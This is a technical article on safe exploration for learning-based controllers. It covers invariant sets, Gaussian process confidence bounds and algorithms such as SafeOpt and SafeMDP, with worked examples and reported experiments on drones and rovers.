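# Safe starting regions for learning-based controllers

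## What safe exploration is, and why it needs a known safe start

Safe exploration is the problem of gathering data about a partly unknown system without violating a safety constraint. It arises in control theory and in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its decisions by trial and error. A controller is a rule that converts the current sensor readings into a command, such as a force, a steering angle or a motor voltage. A learning-based controller updates that rule, or the model behind it, using data from the machine it controls. Nearly every method that guarantees safety during exploration starts from states or decisions the engineer already knows are safe.

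Berkenkamp (2019), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a flying robot that must not hit anything. At first it only hovers. Once it has learned something about its own behaviour, it flies slowly enough that it can always stop for an obstacle, and it flies fast only when the data support it. Most reinforcement learning algorithms instead pick actions partly at random, so they eventually try every action, including the ones that crash the robot, which is harmless in a simulator.

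In safe exploration, constraints must hold during learning, so every intermediate version of the controller has to be safe, as well as the final one. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, treat this requirement as the essential difference between safe exploration and safe reinforcement learning in general. Much of the work on safe reinforcement learning limits only the expected, or average, amount of constraint violation, so a system can meet that limit and still violate the constraint often. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* that this limit is typically guaranteed only for the final controller.

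Where a faithful simulator exists, engineers can sensibly train the controller in simulation and switch learning off before deployment, which makes safe exploration unnecessary. Yang and colleagues reply that such simulators are rare for robots and road vehicles, and that a controller trained in simulation still meets uncertainty once it leaves the region where its behaviour is well understood. Safe exploration also does not address unsafe behaviour that comes from giving the learner the wrong objective, which even a perfect model of the system would not prevent.

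### States, inputs and constraints

The state $x$ collects the quantities that describe the system now. For a car driving straight at a wall, two numbers suffice: the distance $d$ to the wall and the speed $v$. The input $u$ is what the controller can apply, here braking or acceleration. The dynamics are the rule that gives the next state,

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t),$$

and a safety constraint is a condition such as $x_t \in \mathcal{X}$ and $u_t \in \mathcal{U}$ that must hold at every time $t$. For the car, $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of states with $d \ge 0$. Writing $\kappa$ for the controller, so that $u_t = \kappa(x_t)$, turns the dynamics into a rule that runs by itself, $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, \kappa(x_t))$. Reinforcement learning researchers call $\kappa$ a policy.

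Methods differ in which part of this is unknown. In the 2025 paper by Prajapat and colleagues, the constraints are known but $f$ is not. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) covers the reverse case, in which a robot's motion is well understood but the obstacles around it are unmapped. The constraint is $q(x) \ge 0$, where $q$ is unknown and the robot can only measure it, with noise, at the states it visits.

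A steady state is a state $x_s$ in which the system stays as long as the controller holds a suitable constant input $u_s$:

$$f(x_s, u_s) = x_s.$$

A car at rest and a hovering drone are both in a steady state, even though the drone's motors are running. A car driving towards a wall at constant speed is not, because its distance to the wall keeps changing.

### Safe now and already lost

Suppose the car travels at 10 m/s, its brakes can slow it by 4 m/s every second, and the wall stands 10 m ahead. The car still satisfies the constraint $d \ge 0$, but the controller can no longer prevent a violation. The distance a car needs to stop is $v^2/(2b)$, where $b$ is the braking deceleration, and here that is $100/8 = 12.5$ m. Even if the controller brakes as hard as possible from now on, the car will hit the wall about 1.4 seconds later at roughly 4.5 m/s.

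Checking the constraint at the present moment is therefore of little use. What matters is the comparison of braking distance with free distance ahead, and *Safe and efficient collision avoidance control for autonomous vehicles* (2020) describes the vehicle's problem in just these two quantities. The states from which the car can still stop form the set

$$S = \{(d, v) : d \ge v^2/(2b),\; v \ge 0\}.$$

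At 10 m from the wall, this permits speeds up to about 8.9 m/s. The margin is $m = d - v^2/(2b)$. Under full braking, the distance to the wall and the braking distance both shrink at the rate $v$, so $m$ stays constant. A car that starts in $S$ and brakes fully therefore remains in $S$ until it stops. The doomed car began with a margin of −2.5 m, and no input can raise that to zero.

Safety thus belongs to a set of states together with a way of driving. Control theory has a family of terms for such sets. A set $S$ is *positively invariant* under a controller $\kappa$ if the system never leaves it once inside:

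$$x \in S \;\Rightarrow\; f(x, \kappa(x)) \in S.$$

The set above is positively invariant under full braking. A safety argument also requires the set to lie inside the constraint, $S \subseteq \mathcal{X}$, and the controller to respect its input limits. Invariance alone does not guarantee safety, because the set of states in which a crashed car rests against the wall is also positively invariant.

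A *control-invariant* set is one in which some admissible input always keeps the system inside:

$$\text{for every } x \in S \text{ there is a } u \in \mathcal{U} \text{ with } f(x, u) \in S.$$

The same set $S$ is an example, since braking is always available there. The two definitions are similar, and the difference matters mainly in implementation. Control invariance requires only that a suitable input exists, whereas positive invariance is defined for a specific controller that supplies it. If the dynamics are unknown, a learner may be in a control-invariant set but unable to determine which input would keep it there.

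*Robust positive invariance* is the version for systems that are subject to disturbances or imperfectly known. If $w$ is a disturbance from a bounded set $\mathcal{W}$, and $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of all dynamics still considered possible, then $S$ is robustly positively invariant under $\kappa$ when

$$f(x, \kappa(x), w) \in S \quad \text{for every } x \in S,\; w \in \mathcal{W},\; f \in \mathcal{F}.$$

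Suppose the road may be wet and the engineer knows only that full braking gives between 3 and 5 m/s². The engineer must then use the lowest value to define the safe set as $d \ge v^2/6$, and a car at 10 m/s needs 16.7 m of free road instead of 12.5 m. At 14 m from the wall, the car is still safe if its brakes deliver 4 m/s², but the engineer can't guarantee that in advance. Uncertainty about the braking shrinks the region the engineer can certify, and measuring the brakes would enlarge it again without any change to the car.

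*Set-Theoretic Methods in Control* (Blanchini and Miani, 2008) shows the value of feedback with a stock-keeping example. Stock follows $x_{t+1} = x_t - d_t + u_t$, where $d_t$ is now demand, between 1 and 3 units per period, and $u_t$ is production, at most 4 units. The stock must stay between 0 and 4. If the controller produces $4 - x_t$ each period, the next stock is $4 - d_t$, which lies between 1 and 3 whatever the demand, so the interval from 0 to 4 is robustly positively invariant. A production schedule fixed in advance cannot guarantee this for long. Total demand over three periods may be anything from 3 to 9, so under a fixed schedule the possible stock levels span 6 units, while the allowed range spans only 4.

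Yang and colleagues refine the idea by using state-input pairs. Their *feasible zone* is a set of these pairs in which every state meets the constraint, and every next state that the uncertain model allows also belongs to some pair in the zone. This is useful for exploration because one input can be safe in a state where another is not. For example, the zone includes the zero-margin state paired with full braking, but not the same state paired with acceleration.

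### Where the idea of invariance comes from

Control theorists had these tools long before anyone wanted to learn on real machines. In 1942 the mathematician Mitio Nagumo gave the basic test for continuous-time systems: a closed set is positively invariant exactly when, at every point of its boundary, the direction of motion points inwards or along the boundary. (The fully braking car with zero margin moves along the boundary.) Much of the test's appeal is that it doesn't require solving the equations of motion. Positively invariant sets also have an old link to Lyapunov functions, which are energy-like functions of the state that decrease as the system runs. Because such a function can only decrease, the states where its value is below any given level form a positively invariant set.

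Blanchini and Miani trace most of the set-based approach to control to work in the early 1970s on a special kind of dynamic game. Researchers then largely dropped the methods because the computers of the time were not powerful enough, and returned to them when computing improved. Jean-Pierre Aubin's viability theory, which dates from 1976, arrived at much the same objects with applications in biology and economics in mind. Its central notion, the viability kernel, is the set of starting states from which at least one trajectory satisfies the constraints forever. For the car with known brakes, the kernel of $d \ge 0$ is the set $S$. Blanchini's *Set invariance in control* (1999) surveys the use of positively invariant sets in the analysis and design of control systems.

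*Set Invariance and Constrained Control* states the result from this tradition that safe exploration relies on most: a controller can guarantee the constraints for all time if and only if the state lies in a controlled invariant set, which must be robust if there are disturbances. The "if" direction is immediate. For the "only if" direction, take all the states from which the constraints can be kept forever. From any of them, some input leads to another state with the same property, so these states form a controlled invariant set. A method that guarantees safety over an unlimited time therefore relies on an invariant set, even if its description doesn't use the term.

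### Why the first step needs prior knowledge

All of this presupposes some knowledge of $f$, and a learner may have very little. With none, it cannot certify any first action as safe. If every function is a candidate for the dynamics, then for any state $x$, any input $u$, and any point $y$ outside the constraint set, some candidate has $f(x, u) = y$, and there are no data yet to rule it out. This holds even for gentle inputs, since calling an input gentle already assumes something about the dynamics.

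Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues (2023) make this argument about choosing a starting point in *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems*. They then set up a formal safe learning problem in which the learner is given a set of candidate dynamics instead of knowing nothing about them. Berkenkamp makes the same observation about the first control input and concludes that a safe starting point is the minimal assumption. For unknown constraints, Prajapat and colleagues (2024) remark that without an assumption about an initial safe set "we do not even know where to start".

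The argument is hard to dispute, but it shows only that something must narrow the set of candidates before the first action. This could be a list of safe states, a bound on the error of a physical model, or a controller with a long record of safe operation, if one assumes that the record carries over. The argument does not apply to anyone who accepts some failures during learning.

A safe starting point is also not sufficient. Suppose a learner knows one safe state and input, tries them a hundred times, and assumes nothing else about $f$. It is still as uncertain about the neighbouring input as it was at the outset, because a function without any regularity can change completely over a tiny distance. The learner needs a rule for using the data it has to predict what happens at states and inputs it hasn't tried. Yang and colleagues prove a version of this, showing that once a feasible zone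 is as large as the current model permits, it can grow only if data from inside the zone improve the model outside it, which requires an assumption of continuity. A common one is Lipschitz continuity, which limits how fast the function can change from point to point. But the learner can use that limit to bound the function elsewhere only if it already knows at least one value.

Berkenkamp criticises methods that rely on human supervision, or on a known backup strategy at every state, for more or less assuming the problem away, but denies that requiring a known safe starting point does the same. The initial controller can perform arbitrarily badly and needs to be safe only from its own starting state. For a car that should lap a track quickly, it could stand still or creep along the middle of the lane. The fast lap lies far outside the region where such a controller can be shown to be safe.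 This argument seems right as far as it goes, but how much a safe start assumes depends on the system, since an aeroplane in flight cannot stand still as a car can.

### A place to begin and a place to return to

A learner can take its first measurement in the starting region and can return there later. Discussions of safe exploration often do not distinguish these two uses.

Only the first job matters when every trial begins afresh, because the controller doesn't have to bring the machine back itself. Suppose an engineer is tuning a controller's gains and resets the machine after each trial, which means returning it to the same initial state from outside. The starting region is then a safe seed, one or more settings known to be acceptable before any data come in.

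On a machine that runs continuously, the learner must itself drive the machine from each measurement to the next, and every excursion must end safely. Halting the experiment does not ensure this, because a car travelling at 10 m/s keeps moving after the program stops. Yang and colleagues explicitly rule out avoiding a violation by stopping the interaction just before an unsafe state.

The *reachable returnable set* captures both jobs in one definition. In the 2024 paper by Prajapat and colleagues it is, for a start set $\mathbb{X}_s$, an end set $\mathbb{X}_e$, a set $\mathcal{S}$ of states that meet the constraint and a time limit $T$,

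$$\mathcal{R}_T(\mathbb{X}_s, \mathbb{X}_e, \mathcal{S}) = \{x(t') : x(0) \in \mathbb{X}_s,\; x(T) \in \mathbb{X}_e,\; x(t) \in \mathcal{S} \text{ for all } t \in [0, T]\},$$

where $t'$ is any time between 0 and $T$, and $x(\cdot)$ is any motion that the system can carry out with admissible inputs. In words, it contains every state that lies on some safe round trip. The start set and the end set appear separately in the formula, although in practice they are usually the same known region. A spot one metre from the wall belongs to the set if the car can creep up to it, stop and reverse home within the time limit. The same spot at 10 m/s does not.

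To stay safe, the system only needs a safe way to reach some region where it can remain safely forever. This need not be the known safe region, but that is the only one the learner can be sure of at the start. Many methods therefore preserve the ability to return but seldom use it. For example, a predictive controller plans some steps ahead, carries out the beginning of the plan, and then plans again. It can require every plan to end in a *terminal set*, a region where a safe continuation always exists. If it finds no new plan, it completes the old one, and then a *backup controller*, a known controller that keeps the system safe inside the terminal set, takes over. The 2025 method of Prajapat and colleagues works this way, so it does not waste time on actual return trips.

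The region to which the learner must be able to return can also grow. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026), a method for systems in which the same input can lead to different next states, starts with a given safe set $S_0$. In each round, it identifies states that the data now indicate are safe, selects those from which the system can return to the *current* safe set, and then keeps only the ones it can safely reach. After the first round, the current safe set is one the method has computed, but its justification still depends on $S_0$.

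### Confidence bounds, and what they certify

The most common rule for extrapolating from visited to unvisited points is a Gaussian process. This is a statistical model of an unknown function, say the constraint function $q$, that gives a prediction and a measure of its uncertainty at every point. It treats the values of $q$ at any finite collection of points as jointly normally distributed, and a function $k(x, x')$, the kernel, sets how strongly the values at $x$ and $x'$ go together. Typically the correlation is high for close neighbours and fades with distance. After $n$ noisy measurements, collected in a vector $y$, the prediction $\mu_n$ and the uncertainty $\sigma_n$ are

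$$\mu_n(x) = k_n(x)^{\top}(K_n + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} y, \qquad \sigma_n^2(x) = k(x, x) - k_n(x)^{\top}(K_n + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_n(x).$$

Here $k_n(x)$ lists the kernel values between $x$ and the measured points, $K_n$ the values among the measured points themselves, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. Near the data $\sigma_n$ is small, and far away it goes back to its original size. Confidence bounds follow by adding and subtracting a multiple of the uncertainty:

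$$l_n(x) = \mu_n(x) - \sqrt{\beta_n}\,\sigma_n(x), \qquad u_n(x) = \mu_n(x) + \sqrt{\beta_n}\,\sigma_n(x).$$

The multiplier determines whether the bounds can be trusted. Prajapat and colleagues' 2024 paper uses $\sqrt{\beta_n} = B + 4\sigma\sqrt{\gamma_n + 1 + \log(1/p)}$. With probability at least $1 - p$, the true $q$ then lies between the bounds at all points and after every measurement. Here $\gamma_n$ is the most information that $n$ measurements could provide, and $B$ is a bound on the complexity of $q$, as measured by the kernel. The guarantee assumes that $B$ is correct, so $B$ is a second piece of prior knowledge, less visible than the starting region. The paper's method also keeps the tightest bounds found so far, so a point once certified stays certified.

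The bounds define two sets. The *pessimistic safe set* contains the points that are safe even in the worst case the data allow, $\{x : l_n(x) \ge 0\}$. The *optimistic safe set* contains the points that are safe in the best case, $\{x : u_n(x) \ge 0\}$. As long as the bounds hold, every point in the pessimistic set is safe, and every safe point is in the optimistic set. The learner may act only in the pessimistic set. It uses the optimistic set to identify points that might still be worth learning about, and it can ignore any point outside that set.

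A small calculation shows how the sets develop. Let $x$ be a single number, let the kernel be $e^{-(x - x')^2/2}$, the noise variance 0.01 and the multiplier 2, and let the prediction before any data be zero everywhere. Then $l_0 = -2$ and $u_0 = 2$ at every point. The optimistic set is the whole line and the pessimistic set is empty, so the learner has no permitted first move without a safe seed. Suppose the engineer vouches for $x = 0$, and a measurement there gives $q = 1$. The pessimistic set then runs from about −0.46 to 0.46. A second measurement, at 0.45 with the result 0.8, moves its right-hand edge out to about 0.85. The learner has now certified points that were not covered by the engineer's seed or the first measurement, and it has measured only at points already established as safe.

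The construction is similar for unknown dynamics. Prajapat and colleagues (2025) fit one Gaussian process to each component of the state and define $\mathcal{F}_n$ as the set of all functions that stay within the bounds. A plan is pessimistically safe if it meets the constraints and ends in the safe set for every $f$ in $\mathcal{F}_n$, and optimistically safe if it does so for at least one.

However, the lower bound $l_n$ applies to single states, so it has the same problem as the braking car example. When the car is ten metres from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, it certainly satisfies the constraint $d \ge 0$. A pessimistic set built from that constraint alone would include this state, even though the car would crash. For a system that moves, the learner must replace $\mathcal{S}$ with the pessimistic set in the reachable returnable set and make only the round trips that remain. Data can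 enlarge $\mathcal{S}$, but the set where the first round trip starts and must end has to come from another source.

Researchers hold five main views of what the initial safe set should be. Some require only a few decisions known to be safe, with a reset between trials. A second group starts from one steady state or a set of them, and a third requires an invariant set with a backup controller. A fourth computes the region from prior knowledge, such as a rough model, recorded data or an existing policy. A fifth does without a certified region and accepts weaker guarantees. The views differ in how far exploration can get from a given start, and in whether an engineer can trust the assumption and has the resources to satisfy it.

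## Starting from a few decisions known to be safe

Engineers tuning a controller usually have one that already works, though not very well. On one view, a learner needs only that controller to start. The learner takes its parameter setting as the safe seed and grows the set of safe settings from it. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, remark that safe parameters with poor performance often come from a simulation or from general knowledge of the machine.

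The other advantage is that the learner needs no model of the dynamics, whereas robust control methods need both a model and an accurate description of how wrong it may be. The learner picks parameters, runs a trial, and records a number, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle during that trial. The unknown function from parameters to that number includes the effects of everything in between, such as motor delays and software nobody can inspect. However, the machine must be reset before each trial, and the chosen parameters must be safe for the whole trial.

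### How SafeOpt grows the safe set

The standard algorithm is SafeOpt. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced it for problems such as choosing electrical stimulation patterns for patients with spinal cord injuries, where a physician can begin with patterns similar to ones already known to be harmless. The learner chooses from a finite set $D$ of decisions, and $x$ now stands for a decision, such as a pair of controller gains, instead of a state. Each decision has an unknown value that the learner can measure only with noise, and the learner must never choose a decision with a value below a given threshold. Let $q(x)$ be the value minus the threshold, so that $x$ is safe when $q(x) \ge 0$. SafeOpt looks for the decision with the largest $q$, so $q$ measures both safety and performance.

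In this setting, a decision does not affect which decisions are available next. Sui and colleagues chose this restriction because it allows a simpler algorithm and stronger guarantees than exploration in a dynamical system.

SafeOpt needs a non-empty seed $S_0$ of safe decisions, a bound $B$ on the complexity of $q$, and a Lipschitz constant $L$ for $q$:

$$|q(x) - q(x')| \le L\,d(x, x'),$$

where $d$ is the distance between two decisions. In every round, SafeOpt tightens the Gaussian process bounds $l_n(x)$ and $u_n(x)$ and then updates the safe set:

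$$S_n = \bigcup_{x \in S_{n-1}} \{x' \in D : l_n(x) - L\,d(x, x') \ge 0\}.$$

A decision $x'$ is added to the safe set if some decision already in the set has a lower bound high enough that the function's value at $x'$ would still be safe even if the function decreased at its maximum possible rate between the two.

SafeOpt measures only decisions in two subsets of the safe set $S_n$. The *expanders* are the decisions that might enlarge the safe set. A decision $x$ is an expander if there is an uncertified $x'$ with $u_n(x) - L\,d(x, x') \ge 0$, so a good enough result at $x$ would certify $x'$. The *potential maximisers* are the decisions that might still be the best in the safe set, because their upper bounds are at least as high as the highest lower bound in the set. SafeOpt measures the decision with the widest interval in either subset.

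### A one-dimensional example

Suppose the decisions are numbers from 0 upwards, the Lipschitz constant is 1, and the seed is $x = 0$. After some measurements at the seed, the lower bound on $q(0)$ is 0.6. Since $q$ can fall by at most 1 per unit of distance, it cannot become negative before $x = 0.6$, so SafeOpt certifies everything from 0 to 0.6. It then measures at $x = 0.6$ and obtains a lower bound of 0.35 on $q(0.6)$. This extends the safe set to $0.6 + 0.35 = 0.95$, although the learner has tried nothing beyond 0.6.

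Suppose the true function is $q(x) = 0.7 - \tfrac{5}{12}x$ and noise keeps each bound 0.1 away from the true value, which reproduces the two lower bounds above. If the learner always measures at the edge, the edge moves to 0.6, 0.95, 1.15 and 1.27, with steps that shrink as it approaches 1.44, where the lower bound reaches zero. The true boundary is at 1.68, so all decisions between 1.44 and 1.68 are safe, but the learner cannot certify them at this accuracy.

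The example also shows why SafeOpt needs expanders. At $x = 0.6$ the interval runs from 0.35 to 0.55, below the lower bound of 0.6 at the seed, so this decision cannot be the best. It is still worth measuring again, because a value at its upper bound would show that decisions as far as 1.15 are safe.

The safe region stops growing earlier when the set of decisions is finite. If the available decisions are 0.1 apart, the last one SafeOpt can certify is 1.3, because the lower bound there, about 0.06, is too small to cover the next gap. With a more cautious $L = 2$, it gets only as far as 1.0. Setting $L$ too high therefore shrinks the region SafeOpt can certify, and setting it too low can lead it to certify unsafe decisions.

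### A guarantee relative to the seed

Sui and colleagues ask what the best possible safe learner could achieve, given that it can learn $q$ only to within an error $\varepsilon$. Their *reachability operator* adds to a set $S$ everything that such knowledge of $S$ would certify:

$$R_\varepsilon(S) = S \cup \{x \in D : \text{there is an } x' \in S \text{ with } q(x') - \varepsilon - L\,d(x', x) \ge 0\}.$$

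If we apply the operator to the seed repeatedly until it adds no more decisions, we get the set $\bar R_\varepsilon(S_0)$. In the example, with decisions 0.1 apart and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this set runs from 0 to 1.3. A learner that relies on the Lipschitz rule and never gets more accurate than $\varepsilon$ cannot certify any decision outside this set as safe, so Sui and colleagues compare SafeOpt with the best decision in $\bar R_\varepsilon(S_0)$ instead of the best decision overall.

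Their theorem states that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, two things hold together. Every decision SafeOpt tries is safe, and after at most $t^*$ rounds the decision with the highest lower bound is within $\varepsilon$ of that benchmark. Here $t^*$ is the smallest whole number with

$$\frac{t^*}{\beta_{t^*}\gamma_{t^*}} \ge \frac{C\,(|\bar R_0(S_0)| + 1)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are the quantities familiar from the confidence bounds and $C$ depends on the noise. A larger reachable region takes longer to explore, and halving $\varepsilon$ raises the bound on the number of rounds at least fourfold. The proof works in stages. While the safe set stays the same, the expanders and potential maximisers can only become fewer, and their intervals shrink. Once the widest interval is narrower than $\varepsilon$, either the next measurement enlarges the safe set or the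 learner has already certified all of $\bar R_\varepsilon(S_0)$.

The theorem holds for any non-empty safe seed, but its benchmark depends on the seed. If the seed lies in a small safe pocket, SafeOpt fulfils the guarantee by finding the best decision in that pocket. The guarantee does not cover safe regions disconnected from the seed, which *GoSafe* (2021) tries to reach. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) instead requires a seed rich enough to rule out this problem, which allows it to compare its method with the true optimum. For linear constraints, the required number of seed points grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions.

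In practice, many users drop the Lipschitz constant. Sui and colleagues noted that SafeOpt can certify a decision directly from its Gaussian process bound, $l_n(x) \ge 0$. Berkenkamp and colleagues recommend this because engineers find it easier to choose a kernel than a Lipschitz constant. They prove that the method remains safe if the confidence bounds hold, but they lose the proof that it explores the whole reachable set. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) deals with this by redefining the reachable set as everything a learner could certify from the seed, without a separate Lipschitz rule, under every well-behaved function that the Gaussian process allows.

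### Early experiments, from films to quadrotors

Sui and colleagues first ran SafeOpt on 100 random functions over a 50 × 50 grid, with 100 seeds for each. They compared it with a simpler rule that always picks the most promising decision certified as safe. That rule sometimes got stuck at a local optimum because it passed over low-value decisions at the edge of the safe set, even when measuring them would have expanded the set.

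SafeOpt was also tested on film recommendation, using recorded ratings and taking the average rating as the safety threshold. One user's seed was a single film, *Return of the Jedi*. An optimiser without a safety rule suggested a film below the threshold on its fourth attempt, while SafeOpt's first four suggestions were all acceptable. Over longer runs, SafeOpt did make unsafe recommendations, but very rarely. Real ratings may not satisfy the theorem's assumptions, and even when they do, the guarantee allows for a small probability of failure.

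The quadrotor experiments applied the idea to a real machine. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) adapted SafeOpt to work without a Lipschitz constant, and Berkenkamp and colleagues then extended it to handle several constraints separate from the performance measure. They flew a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0 and had no model of its built-in controller, which is proprietary. In each trial the drone had five seconds to move one metre sideways. The algorithm started from one pair of gains with which the drone flew stably but poorly. After 30 trials it had found gains that gave a fast, smooth response, and no trial had fallen below the safety threshold.

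In a second experiment on the same drone, Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned a different controller and again defined safety by performance alone, this time measured as tracking error. The algorithm moved towards aggressive settings that made the drone follow the target closely but amplified measurement noise, and a serious crash ended the run. The seed had been safe, but the constraint did not describe what makes a quadrotor crash. When the researchers added a limit of 0.5 radians per second on the drone's rate of rotation, the search stopped before it reached the dangerous settings.

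Berkenkamp and colleagues also showed that data from one task can supply the seed for another. After tuning the drone to fly a circle at 1 m/s, they added speed as an input to the Gaussian process, so results at one speed also gave information about slightly higher speeds. The algorithm could then raise the speed step by step to 1.8 m/s, always choosing a speed for which it already knew safe parameters. All these experiments tuned only two parameters at a time, and they describe the method as mostly suited to problems with few dimensions.

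### Newer methods for repeated trials

Recent work has kept the initial safe set but changed other assumptions. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) addresses different kinds of measurement noise. Scenario programming replaces a requirement over all possible random outcomes with one over a finite number of samples, and bounds the remaining risk. The method still starts from a non-empty set of safe parameters, and its theorem guarantees safety and convergence to the best parameters in the reachable set.

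Its reachability operator has the same form as SafeOpt's, but it replaces $L$ with the norm of the constraint function, the quantity that $B$ bounds, and measures distance through the kernel:

$$d_k(x, x') = \sqrt{k(x, x) - 2k(x, x') + k(x', x')}.$$

With the kernel $e^{-(x - x')^2/2}$, a norm of 1 and a lower bound of 0.6 at the seed, this rule certifies everything within about 0.63 of the seed, much as the Lipschitz rule did with $L = 1$. The engineer then has to justify one smoothness assumption instead of two. Because the method works directly with this safe set, it also keeps the exploration guarantee that the version without a Lipschitz constant lacks.

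*Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) includes the reset in the problem, which SafeOpt does not. It studies systems under continuous random disturbance, such as a drone in turbulent air. A decision here is a parameter setting $\theta$ for the controller together with a duration $T$. The learner starts with at least one control known to be safe with high probability. The method also requires a safe run known to end in a region from which a reset is possible. That region may be large for a drone, but a batch chemical reactor may allow a reset only before irreversible reactions take place.

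The method then proceeds as follows:

1. It runs the chosen control several times from the same initial conditions and estimates how the resulting states are distributed.
2. From this it estimates the probability that the state is safe and the probability that the system can be reset, and it fits a model to each as well as to the dynamics.
3. It admits a new control only if the lower confidence bounds on both probabilities are high enough, at least $1 - \varepsilon$ for safety and $1 - \xi$ for the reset.
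4. Among the admissible controls it runs the one about which it is most uncertain, and it stops when this uncertainty falls below a chosen level.

The learner doesn't need a model of the dynamics to start, but it has one by the end. It assumes that the probability distribution of the state varies smoothly with the control, time and the state itself. It also needs bounds on the complexity of the safety and reset functions.

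Brogat-Motte and colleagues also require the system to be in the safe region with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$ at each moment, which is a weaker condition than requiring a whole run to be safe with that probability. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, a run with ten independent moments of 5% risk each would meet the condition but have about a 40% chance of at least one violation.

### When the decisions are states

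A rover exploring a landscape cannot be reset between measurements, so it needs a safe path to each new location and back. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) adapts SafeOpt to this case with an algorithm called SafeMDP. The states form a finite graph. The learner knows which state each action leads to, but not the safety value $q(s)$ of each state $s$.

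SafeMDP enlarges a set $S$ only by states that pass three tests:

$$R_\varepsilon(S) = R^{\text{safe}}_\varepsilon(S) \cap R^{\text{reach}}(S) \cap \bar R^{\text{ret}}\big(R^{\text{safe}}_\varepsilon(S), S\big).$$

$R^{\text{safe}}_\varepsilon(S)$ is SafeOpt's operator and contains the states that the Lipschitz rule certifies. $R^{\text{reach}}(S)$ contains the states reachable from $S$ in one action. The last set contains the states from which some path leads back to $S$ through certified states only. For example, a crater might have a flat floor and a slope that the rover can drive down but cannot climb. The floor may be safe to stand on, and SafeOpt's rule could certify it, but SafeMDP leaves it out because the rover could not get back.

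The seed has to satisfy the same requirement, so paths inside the seed must connect any two of its states in both directions. Turchetta and colleagues point out that a single state meets this condition if some action, such as standing still, leads back to it. They don't need a backup controller, since the known graph and the certified states provide a path back to the seed. Their theorem guarantees that, with high probability, the rover never visits an unsafe state and eventually certifies every state in $\bar R_\varepsilon(S_0)$.

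Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP in simulation on a 120 × 70 metre piece of real Martian terrain, divided into one-metre squares. The rover can climb slopes of up to 30°, and they set the threshold at 25° to leave a margin. In 525 measurements, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without attempting an unsafe move. A version without the return condition soon got stuck in a state with no safe path to its next target, and a version that checked the return but not the slope drove over the edge of the crater. However, the experiment departed from the theorem's settings by certifying moves directly from the Gaussian process and using narrower confidence intervals, which aim for safety at each step instead of over the whole run.

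Gaussian processes also become slow as data accumulate, because the time for an exact update grows with the cube of the number of measurements. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, replace the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements. Each new measurement changes the estimates only for states within a fixed distance $\lambda$, so the update time doesn't grow with the amount of data. Their algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, keeps the safe seed, the known graph and the return condition. Its only smoothness assumption is a known Lipschitz constant.

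The drawback is a less precise estimate. A measurement taken at distance $\lambda$ may differ from the true local value by up to $L\lambda$, and no amount of data removes this error. Murali and colleagues used $L = 0.08$ and $\lambda = 1$, so their confidence interval always extends at least 0.08 to either side of the estimate. A state's estimate must therefore clear the threshold by at least 0.16 before the algorithm can certify a neighbour one unit away. This helps explain why they report that the algorithm needs more measurements than the competing one.

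That rival is SNO-MDP, from *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2020), which uses Gaussian processes and looks for reward as well as safe states. On a 40 × 40 grid of Martian terrain, CoLSafe-MDP finished exploring in 0.79 seconds with no violations, while SNO-MDP took 10.73 seconds and committed one. Murali and colleagues also report 1,979 certified safe states for CoLSafe-MDP and 674 for SNO-MDP. The figure of 1,979 is hard to accept as it stands, because the grid has only 1,600 cells, about a sixth of them unsafe. The difference in speed does not depend on this count and follows from how the algorithm works.

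Both methods assume that an action always has the same result. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* drops this assumption, so it needs a stronger seed. The seed must be control-invariant despite the randomness, so a single safe cell is not enough if the robot might slip off it. The robot must also be able to return to the current safe set with probability one, however often it slips, without leaving the states already established as safe. When the robot heads for a new state, every state it might land in must meet the same condition.

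The tests used a simulated grid world with severe noise, where a move went in the intended direction with probability 0.35 and otherwise to one of the two adjacent diagonals. In 80 trials, *Safe Stochastic Explorer* always reached its goal and never violated the constraint. A comparison method that planned as though moves were reliable succeeded in 35% of the trials and violated the constraint in the other 65%.

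For continuous state spaces, the method drops the return condition because tracking the necessary sets takes too much computation. Over 425 runs, it reached the goal 70% of the time, compared with 42% for the comparison method, and violated the constraint in about 7% of runs, compared with 50%. A variant that narrows its confidence intervals whenever it gets stuck raised the success rate to 88% and the violation rate to about 10%.

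The same trade-off appeared when a simulated robot arm had to push past objects of unknown weight without tipping them over. When the method assumed slightly more randomness in the motion, violations fell from 3.6% of 55 trials to none, but the success rate fell from 82% to 76%.

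## Starting from one steady state or a set of them

A machine that can stop has an obvious safe seed because it can stay at rest. Many researchers therefore start exploration from a single steady state, or from all the steady states they have certified so far using data.

SafeMDP could already start from a discrete version of this seed, a single state in which the rover can stand still. But it needs a finite map of states and moves, while a real vehicle has momentum and moves continuously. In 2024 Prajapat and colleagues extended the approach to continuous, non-linear motion with SageMPC, which uses model predictive control (MPC). SageMPC keeps the return condition that *Safe Stochastic Explorer* drops for continuous states. It avoids the heavy computation by solving one planning problem at a time, and every solution includes a safe way back.

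### Four conditions on the safe set

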